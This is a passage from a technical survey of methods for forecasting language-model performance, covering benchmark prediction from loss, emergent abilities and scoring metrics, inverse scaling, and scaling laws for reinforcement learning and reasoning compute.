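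To measure the effect, Schaeffer and colleagues tracked individual questions across five model families. For about 90% of questions on ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. That share fell to 40% after they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the available options, and it fell further when they scored each answer as right or wrong. Larger models usually gave the wrong options more probability too, but by amounts that varied by orders of magnitude.

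One proposal is to forecast the probability of each wrong option on each question. Bhagia and colleagues tried a simpler method, a task loss that includes the wrong options. Given a model's actual loss, this version predicted accuracy better than the ordinary task loss did, but it was harder to forecast. It also varied so little that on PIQA a difference of 0.04 separated guessing from 83% accuracy. Using it raised the error in forecasting MMLU accuracy from less than 1 point to 9 or 10. The ordinary task loss leaves out the wrong options, but the S-curve that converts it to accuracy captures their average effect in the small models. The forecast works if that effect stays the same in larger ones.

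### Observational scaling laws

Training even a small ladder of models takes more compute than many researchers have. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) instead pools models that other people have already trained. A single curve against compute doesn't fit all of these models, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute. The paper therefore replaces compute with a measure of ability derived from scores on common benchmarks.

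They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families. Principal component analysis, which looks for weighted combinations of scores that capture most of the differences between models, reduced the eight scores to three numbers. These accounted for about 97% of the variation. The first, which roughly measures general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The others emphasized reasoning and programming. Within a family, general ability rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Ruan and colleagues then fitted an S-curve that predicts a new benchmark from the three numbers:

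score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's three ability measures, σ is the S-shaped function, and the other constants come from the fit.

They tested the method on two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, in which a model takes actions over many rounds. A curve fitted to weaker models accurately predicted GPT-4's scores, and programming ability was an important factor in the prediction. The test was small because they held out only the top tenth of models on each benchmark, which was GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one and GPT-4 alone on the other.

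In a later and better test, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves remained accurate on the four tasks the paper highlights. Earlier researchers had described performance on all four as improving abruptly.

A laboratory planning a new model can't use this method in place of a ladder, because the method requires that model's scores on common benchmarks, or a forecast of them from earlier models in the same family. It is more useful to someone who has designed a new benchmark or prompting technique and wants to know how stronger models will do. For that purpose, curves fitted to 12 well-chosen models were nearly the same as those fitted to 47.

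### Reasoning and agentic tasks in 2026

Average loss on web text is a poor guide to benchmark scores when models differ in their data and later training. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families on difficult mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the ranking by web-text loss, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They then ran each model over worked solutions written by stronger models and measured, for example, how often its most probable token matched the solution and how uncertain it was. A weighted combination of 80 such measures raised the correlation to 0.81.

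The idea is that a model too weak to solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the preceding ones. But the weights came from some of the same models' benchmark scores on other tasks, and the best single measure reached only 0.54. In a separate test within single training runs, Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute with about half the error of existing methods. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also drops the average and trains a small network to predict accuracy from the probabilities of individual tokens and the model's earlier scores.

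Scores on agentic benchmarks also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and receive the results. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates separate abilities for models and scaffolds on four coding benchmarks. It also estimates each task's difficulty from features such as its description, reference solution and tests. The method can predict results for a new pairing of a model and a scaffold if each has appeared in other tests, but it can't predict scores for a model that hasn't been trained yet.

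Agentic tests are expensive to run, so *PACE* (2026) looks for cheaper questions that can predict their results. SWE-Bench, for instance, requires planning, writing code and checking it, and ordinary benchmarks measure all three. Ruan and colleagues use the same reasoning to predict agents' scores from common benchmarks.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) fits a law to 849 models trained on synthetic tool-use tasks that vary in the number of apps, the number of tasks per app, and the amount and complexity of the data behind each task. For the runs with the most compute, a law based only on the quantity of data had an average error of 0.171 in normalized score. Including the composition of the data cut the error to 0.029. More apps raised the highest score models could reach, so a team that only generated more tasks for the same few apps would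 have overestimated its returns. The law extrapolated to budgets up to 16 times larger, but this was tested on the study's own diagnostic tasks, so it may not hold on other agentic benchmarks.

### What makes a benchmark predictable

The most important requirement is that the small models already do better than guessing. OpenAI applied this requirement when choosing problems, as did Gadre and colleagues, and Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance. The small models must also be trained with enough compute. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the total compute for their small models from 3.2% of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute to 0.1%, the relative error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models helped more than training small ones for longer.

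A benchmark also needs enough questions, because random error in the measured score limits how closely any forecast can reliably match it. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly, its score on the 500 questions of OpenBookQA has a standard error of 2.2 points. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points.

High noise in the task loss late in training is another reason to distrust a forecast, but low noise does not show that a forecast is accurate. Over the last ten checkpoints of the ladder's largest run, the loss varied by 0.09% on HellaSwag and by 1.76% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Across ten benchmarks, Bhagia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between noise in the loss and the error of the S-curve, but most of that correlation comes from one benchmark, WinoGrande. For the complete two-step forecast, the correlation calculated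 from their figures is only about 0.3. ARC Challenge had the largest error even though its noise was below average.

Forecast accuracy also depends on the format of the questions. Bhagia and colleagues' main forecasts are for tests that score each answer separately and count the one with the lowest loss as the model's choice. Many published scores come from a different format, which shows the model all the options and asks for a letter. Models with fewer than several billion parameters do no better than chance in this format, so the ladder could not be used to forecast these scores. Bhagia and colleagues instead fitted the S-curve to checkpoints from the large models, taken up to halfway through training for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to a quarter of the way for the 13-billion one. The resulting forecasts for MMLU were within half a point, but they could not inform the decision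 to start the runs because they required checkpoints from them.

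## Predicting abilities that appear abruptly

The benchmark forecasts in the previous section work only if small models already do better than guessing. If every model in a ladder scores at chance, there is no trend to extend, and a larger model may still do well on the task. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if large models have it and smaller ones lack it. Scores stay near chance until training compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above chance.

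One case is arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion parameters and 10^23 FLOP. Another case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance with a single example in the prompt, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause and suggested a different design. PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later beat chance at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the task did not require a different design.

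Training and prompting methods can have thresholds too. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, helped LaMDA with mathematical word problems only when training compute reached about 10^23 FLOP. A laboratory that tried it only on small models would have dropped it. These thresholds can fall. Wei and colleagues expected better data to lower them, and other researchers soon got small models to follow instructions, which had at first seemed to require a large model.

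### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L.

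| Chance of getting each token right | Average wrong tokens out of ten | Ten-token answers fully right | 100-token answers fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | under 0.001% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% | under 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes an average of three wrong tokens from a ten-token answer but raises the exact-match score by only 11 points. A further rise to 0.99 removes about two more wrong tokens and adds 80 points. Early progress doesn't show up on a small test, because a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would usually score zero on 100 questions.

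To connect this to scaling, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that the loss per token falls as a power of model size N. The exact-match score is then:

exp(−L × (c/N)^a)

On a logarithmic axis, a longer answer shifts this curve towards larger models by a factor of L^(1/a) without making it steeper. With an exponent of 0.35, close to the one fitted to the Chinchilla runs, going from 11% to 90% would take a model about 7,000 times as large, so the rise is gradual. An abrupt rise therefore also requires the loss on the task to fall faster than the loss on ordinary text, or too few models of intermediate size to show a gradual rise. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one cause of abrupt rises. Of the four GPT-3 models they could query, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

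"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether abilities seem to appear abruptly because of how performance is measured, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With exact-match scoring but many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance.

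They also examined BIG-bench, on which researchers had reported many emergent abilities. Over 92% of the abilities in a hand-labelled list appeared under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives one point if the right option is the most probable and zero otherwise. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench tasks use those metrics, because common metrics would produce most of the claims anyway. Stronger evidence is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the same models were evaluated with the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

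Chance may explain some of the other claims. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, which with about 40 metrics and 10 model families give tens of thousands of combinations in which to find a jump. Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that some of the reported emergent abilities were products of the analysis, but they did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### What a smoother metric leaves unexplained

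People often need a model's whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* makes the same calculation for long tasks. If a task takes 1,000 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99.9% of steps right finishes 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.99% right finishes 90% of the time. A small change in reliability can therefore produce an abrupt change in usefulness. These figures are only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and an agent can sometimes notice and correct its own.

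Finding a smooth curve after the fact is also not enough to forecast when an ability will appear. Wei and colleagues had already measured the loss on the correct answers for six emergent BIG-bench tasks and found that it improved while the scores were still near chance. They pointed out that this did not tell them at what scale the scores would rise. To predict that, a laboratory has to know how the smooth quantity converts into the score it cares about, and it can't learn this from models that all score zero.

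Some thresholds also remain when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese and tested them throughout training. Scores improved steadily from the start on 8 of 12 benchmarks. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese counterpart, C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K mathematics problems), all three models scored at chance until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores rose gradually.

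Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained with both measures. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but a model can halve its score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. A model that picks one of four options at random with complete confidence has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 0.25 has a score of 0.75. Only scores below 0.75 show that a model knows something, and those appeared only after the threshold.

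The threshold may partly reflect the test format, since small models can't reliably answer by choosing a letter. But format can't be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues' models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar format. The researchers suspect that the harder tasks need a better model.

Once some model has crossed a loss threshold, a laboratory could forecast when a new model trained on the same data will cross it, whatever the new model's size. The laboratory can't apply the figure of 2.2 to other data or another tokenizer, because the losses are not comparable. It also can't know the threshold for an ability that no model has yet shown.

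Some simple tasks have a threshold set by the structure of the network. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a Transformer can solve only with a minimum number of layers, which rises with the problem's difficulty. A network with too few layers fails whatever metric is used. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These results show that real discontinuities can occur, but they don't establish how many of the jumps in large models have such a cause.

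### Sampling until an attempt succeeds

If small models succeed very rarely, a laboratory can measure their progress by letting them try many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called PassUntil. A model keeps generating answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 attempts. If it needs K attempts to succeed r times, its estimated pass rate is r/K. For example, a model that stops after its first correct answer on attempt 2,000 has an estimated pass rate of 0.05%, which an ordinary test would almost certainly have recorded as zero.

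These estimates are rough and tend to be too high. For a question with a true pass rate of 0.1%, stopping at the first success gives an average estimate of about 0.7%, because a few lucky early successes pull the average up. Requiring more successes reduces the bias but takes more attempts.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, one on code and one on a mixture of code and other text. They fitted a curve to models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the pass rates of a model with 2.4 billion. The curve has the same form as the exact-match formula above, with the answer length absorbed into a constant. They fitted it both to the average pass rate and to each question separately. For questions that small models almost never solved, they also used the loss on the correct answer.

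| Task | Actual pass rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first row gives the paper's headline result, a forecast within 0.05% of the actual value. Emoji Movie, in which a model names a film from a string of emoji, is the task in the table that researchers usually cite as emergent. The forecasts for this task were off by 9% and 19%. That accuracy is still impressive for a pass rate of about one in 400, but the target model used only about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest model in the fit.

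Sampling doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses will soon pick the right option. It also did not make performance on every task predictable. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, progress sped up as models grew, so a curve fitted to small models would have underestimated larger ones. On the other three, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, which left gaps in the data.

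Hu and colleagues show that having many steps should slow progress on a task, although this is a common explanation for abrupt progress. If the success rate of each step follows the curve, the steps that improve quickly soon stop mattering, and the slowest one limits further progress. They suggest instead that a large model contains several ways of solving the task, and that a method that is nearly useless in small models can improve faster than the others and eventually overtake them. This explanation fitted the accelerating scores better, but they did not look inside the models to check it. If they are right, the scores of small models may be of little use for predicting abrupt progress, since the method that will matter most contributes almost nothing to them.

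### Fine-tuning models that still score at chance

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to make abilities that appear abruptly detectable in smaller models by fine-tuning them on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that were only prompted, and using more examples raised this threshold further.

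Their method begins with checkpoints from a single pretraining run, all of which score near chance when prompted. They fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of task data and plot the scores against pretraining loss L. For each amount of data, they describe the scores with a flat line that bends upwards at a loss of E:

score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

They then fit a second equation to show how the bend moves with the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

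E = k × (log D)^α + C

Finally, they extrapolate this equation down to the few examples a prompt would contain, to forecast the loss at which a model will begin to do the task without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues tested the equations on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted them to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and compared the forecasts with the results of models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold, and many were considerably closer. An error of 0.1 nats can still represent a lot of compute. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10^22 FLOP would need about 20 times as much compute to lower its loss by that amount.

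They also removed the later checkpoints to test how early the method would work. The method could predict the threshold from models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 times less on CoLA and 1.9 times less on CommonsenseQA. On GSM8K, one forecast between two successful ones failed narrowly. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval covered a factor of a thousand in compute, but for problems its small models could already solve occasionally.

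A fourfold warning is still useful for comparing datasets. Snell and colleagues used the method to predict correctly that the second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would reach the MMLU threshold before the first. They also predicted that a larger Llama 2 would begin to improve on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The existing Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16% of these problems. The forecast cannot be checked because Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size.

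The method needs training examples of the ability in question. These are easy to find for school mathematics but much harder to find for long tasks that combine many skills. Snell and colleagues note that this may make fine-tuning less effective for agents.

### Training the same model many times

A ladder usually has one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025, revised February 2026), Zhao, Qin and colleagues show that relying on a single run per size can produce a jump by chance. They trained small Transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes the runs split into two groups, with some models adding the longer numbers well and others failing badly. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from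 failure to success.

Suppose 30% of training runs learn a skill at one model size and 70% do at the next size up. A team that trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success, which looks like an emergent ability. It has a 9% chance of seeing the reverse, which looks like a larger model losing the ability. In both cases, the chance of success rose from 30% to 70%.

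The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scores with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. They also found a true minimum size for adding the longer numbers. No model with one or two layers learned to do it. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, although most runs succeeded only in considerably larger models. A team with only one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum.

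Pretraining a large model 80 times would take too much compute, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the last attention layer and output layer to random weights and continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that couldn't answer in the required format and a group that scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger models all learned the format. The losses on MMLU answers also split into two groups, but the pretraining losses did not.

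This helps explain why loss is much easier to forecast than abilities. The earlier advice to spread runs across many sizes, instead of repeating one size with different seeds, is sensible for fitting a loss curve but can hide a split between runs that learn a particular skill and runs that don't. A laboratory that suspects a split can repeat its smallest runs, then forecast the chance of success and the score of a successful run separately. No one has shown that these odds can be extrapolated to a large pretraining run. Even if they could be, a forecast of 70% would leave a laboratory that trains its model once unsure whether that run would succeed.

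### Scores that fall and then recover

On some tasks, larger models do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest they ran to find such tasks, with cash prizes. They tested the entries on models trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. Because entrants were searching for such tasks, the number of winners is weak evidence of how common inverse scaling is.

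McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models sometimes do worse on a task. Larger models may follow memorized text instead of the prompt, for instance by completing a famous quotation as usual when told to end it differently. They may imitate mistakes in their training data, such as faulty logic. They may do an easier task that resembles the real one, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing. Or they may learn the wrong lesson from correct examples in the prompt.

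Hindsight Neglect is an example of the last cause. Each question describes a bet and asks whether the person was right to take it. Suppose someone takes a bet with a 5% chance of winning $10 and a 95% chance of losing $50, and wins. The expected result was a loss of $47, so the correct answer is no. But in every example in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. A model that has learned only to check whether the person won would match all the examples and then get the final question wrong.

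Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on Hindsight Neglect, but OpenAI reported that GPT-4 reversed the trend. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already found similar reversals in PaLM. It tested PaLM models with up to 540 billion parameters on all 11 winning tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize. The largest was trained with about five times as much compute as the largest models in the contest. As model size increased, scores fell and then rose on six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

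"Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped" offers an explanation, which it calls speculative, for why performance on some tasks falls and then rises as models grow. In this account, small models can do neither the real task nor a distracting one, so they guess. Medium-sized models learn the distracting task and fall below chance, and large models learn to ignore it. The evidence for the rise is also thin, because the paper tested only four sizes of PaLM and the result depended heavily on the largest. On several tasks, that model still did no better than the smallest. On the four tasks where performance kept declining with size, adding one worked example to the prompt made the curves U-shaped or flat, which suggests that the larger models had some of the needed ability but were doing the wrong task.

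Scores can also improve with scale and then get worse, as they did on Prompt Injection, which tests whether a model obeys an instruction to ignore later instructions. GPT-4 failed an example from another winning task, Resisting Correction, by fixing a spelling mistake in a sentence it was asked to repeat exactly.

A team can sometimes see a decline within a single training run. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested eight Pythia models at eight points in pretraining and found that scores on several of these tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, fell as training went on. On one version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, larger models got worse faster. Checking saved copies of a model can therefore reveal, with little compute, a problem that may grow with scale, but it can't show whether scores will recover in a larger model.

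### Which surprises a laboratory can forecast

Abrupt gains are easiest to predict when they come from all-or-nothing scoring and a program can check the answers. If small models succeed even once in thousands of attempts, a laboratory can fit a curve to their pass rates, and OpenAI's forecast shows that such a curve can hold over a large increase in compute. If small models never succeed, fine-tuning them can give some warning, provided the laboratory has examples of the task, but published tests have tried this only up to about four times the compute of the models used.

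Reversals and accelerating progress are harder to predict, because the small models' scores may follow the wrong trend or no trend at all. If a laboratory suspects a distracting task, it can at least write a version of the test in which the real and distracting tasks have different answers, and check which task its models are doing. For accelerating progress, the best available precaution is to keep testing during the large run instead of relying on a forecast made before it began.

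All these methods require someone to choose the ability in advance and build a test for it, so researchers cannot use them to predict an ability that nobody has thought to measure, even with a better metric or more samples. Wei, Tay and colleagues observed in 2022 that researchers probably did not know the full range of tasks that models could already do from a prompt.

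## Predicting the returns to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The forecasts so far mostly concern base models. Developers then train these models further with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards them for solving tasks, and many of the resulting models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The pretraining laws don't account for the compute used in RL training or in this reasoning.

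In a typical RL set-up for mathematics, the model attempts each problem 16 times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem.

The Chinchilla equation doesn't describe reinforcement learning (RL), because it assumes a fixed body of text. In RL, the model produces its own training data, which changes as the model improves. The rule C ≈ 6ND doesn't apply either, because much of the compute goes into generating attempts. Even a perfect forecast of the base model's loss would not be enough to predict how well the final model performs. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that later training complicates the link between pretraining compute and final performance.

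### A curve with a ceiling

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of RL scaling. It used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, each equal to one processor running for an hour. Most runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. In a standard run, 64 processors generated attempted solutions and 16 updated the model.

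Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems and measured the pass rate on them, the share of attempts that succeed, every 100 training steps. They then fitted this curve to the pass rate R after compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run would approach with unlimited compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Unlike a pretraining ladder, this curve follows a single model through one run.

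As with benchmark accuracy, an S-curve suits a score that has limits at both ends. Loss keeps falling towards its floor, so a power law can describe almost the whole range, but a pass rate has to flatten before it reaches 100%. Well past its midpoint, the S-curve becomes a power law approaching A, so the two differ mainly in how they fit the earlier part of a run, and this affects forecasts. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to their longest run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which implies that the model would eventually solve every problem. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-curve gave 0.645 from both starting points, close to where the run levelled off.

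Researchers still can't determine a ceiling by fitting an S-curve if the data have not begun to approach it. The table shows two invented recipes that both start at 20%. The first has a ceiling of 50%, an M of 3,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.5. The second has a ceiling of 70%, an M of 6,700 GPU-hours and a B of 1.1.

| GPU-hours | First recipe | Second recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.8% | 25.5% |
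| 2,000 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 4,000 | 38.2% | 38.1% |
| 8,000 | 44.4% | 47.4% |
| 16,000 | 47.7% | 56.1% |
| 100,000 | 49.8% | 67.6% |

A team that stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours would have no reason to prefer either recipe. Fitting curves would hardly help, because two curves with very different ceilings pass through almost the same points.

In real runs, the recipe with the higher ceiling can also look worse at first. When Khatri and colleagues increased the batch size from 768 attempts to 2,048, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645, but the midpoint moved from about 2,500 GPU-hours to 10,900. With these fitted values, the larger batch scores higher only after roughly 40,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, depending on the starting pass rate. Letting the model write longer solutions had a similar effect. The 0.035 difference in ceilings between the two batch sizes is not much larger than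 the error, since three repeats of the same run suggested a margin of 0.02 on each estimate.

Other changes had larger effects. Doing the final layer's calculations at 32-bit precision raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing it from the finished recipe made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, so a gain in the ceiling measured with one recipe may not carry over to another.

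Khatri and colleagues' main forecast was for a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. This was an easy test, because the fitted constants allowed the pass rate to rise by at most about 3 points in the second half, so a forecast of no further progress would also have come close. The run is better evidence that the recipe stays stable for that long, which many recipes do not. In the same study, DeepSeek's published recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, as more of its solutions ran into the length limit. The S-curve can't predict such a collapse, but a rising share of cut-off solutions is a warning sign. At the standard batch size, instability typically began when that share reached 10% to 15%.

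Companies often report a straight line instead of an S-curve. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes RL gains that grew with the logarithm of the amount of training over thousands of steps. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows the same pattern for its model's success on training problems, along with smooth gains on tasks it had not trained on. The middle of an S-curve looks nearly straight on a logarithmic axis, so these results are compatible with a ceiling but don't show where it is. Steps are also a poor measure of compute, because each step uses more compute when the model writes longer solutions.

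### The o1 and o3 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong high-school students. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL, the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Accuracy rises fairly steadily in both. The compute axes are logarithmic but have no numbers, so readers can't tell how much compute any point took, or whether RL used 1% or 100% as much as pretraining. OpenAI added only that the constraints on scaling this method "differ substantially" from those of pretraining.

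When it released o3 in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that large-scale RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. It reported that performance was still improving after it had increased both RL compute and reasoning at the time of use by another order of magnitude. A laboratory can't judge from a rising trend alone whether the next tenfold increase is worth its cost.

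### Whether more RL is worth the compute

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), tried to extract that information from the charts. The numbers are missing, but the spacing on the o1 charts suggests that each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more reasoning, but only from about 33% to 66% with more RL. The RL line is about half as steep on a logarithmic axis, so RL needs about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same gain. A hundredfold increase in reasoning therefore raises accuracy about as much as a 10,000-fold increase in RL, and a threefold increase in reasoning about as much as a tenfold increase in RL. A later chart from the o3 launch fits this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute.

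Ord argues that RL could nevertheless be scaled up at first with little extra compute, because it started as a small share of the total. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once RL matches pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached parity between the two by July 2025. Using other estimates of how much inference compute can substitute for pretraining compute, Ord calculates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute. He concludes that the period when RL could be scaled with little extra compute is nearly over.

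The evidence for the exchange rate is limited to lines on one company's charts, for versions of one exam. The effects of the two kinds of compute are also hard to separate, because RL teaches a model to use longer reasoning. Critics add that comparisons between released models mix the effects of changes in the base model, the later training and the test settings.

Critics also reply that developers can reduce the need for longer reasoning by collecting the correct solutions that a model finds with a lot of reasoning, then training the next model to reach them with less. Better methods could also change how much compute a given improvement requires. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute, so the return depends heavily on the base model. These points don't show that RL scales as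 well as pretraining, but they suggest that the million-fold requirement is an extrapolation from the methods of 2024 and 2025.

Even at Ord's exchange rate, more RL can take less total compute than longer reasoning if the model is used heavily. Suppose RL already uses as much compute as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold adds nine times the pretraining compute, once, while the alternative is to triple the compute used for every answer. The two options add equal compute if the model would otherwise use 4.5 times its pretraining compute to answer users. Above that level of use, more RL takes less compute. The threshold for a further tenfold increase in RL is ten times higher.

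### Dividing compute between pretraining and RL

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop pretraining and begin RL, and laboratories vary widely in what they choose. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

Testing many splits with large language models would take too much compute, so Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles with known solutions. Their RL runs were too short to identify a ceiling, so they fitted a straight line:

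R = f(L) + g(N, D) × log₁₀(C/C₀)

Here C is the RL compute and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The first term depends on the pretraining loss L. The second term, the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute, grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens. A better-pretrained model therefore starts RL from a higher level and improves faster. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in one-billion-parameter models they trained on mathematical text.

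Under this law, the best share of compute for RL rises from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. The form of the equation makes such a rise likely, because pretraining brings ever smaller reductions in loss while each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same improvement. If the gains from RL are approaching a ceiling, the law will overestimate the best share for RL. But the trend also appeared in the runs themselves. In the best ones for a 20-million-parameter model, the RL share rose from 5% to 32% as the compute budget grew.

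Theory doesn't settle whether the rise continues. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), pretraining again gets the largest share of compute, but the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the RL budget itself into generating attempts, updating the model and evaluating the answers. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer attempts or updates.

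### Compute spent on each answer

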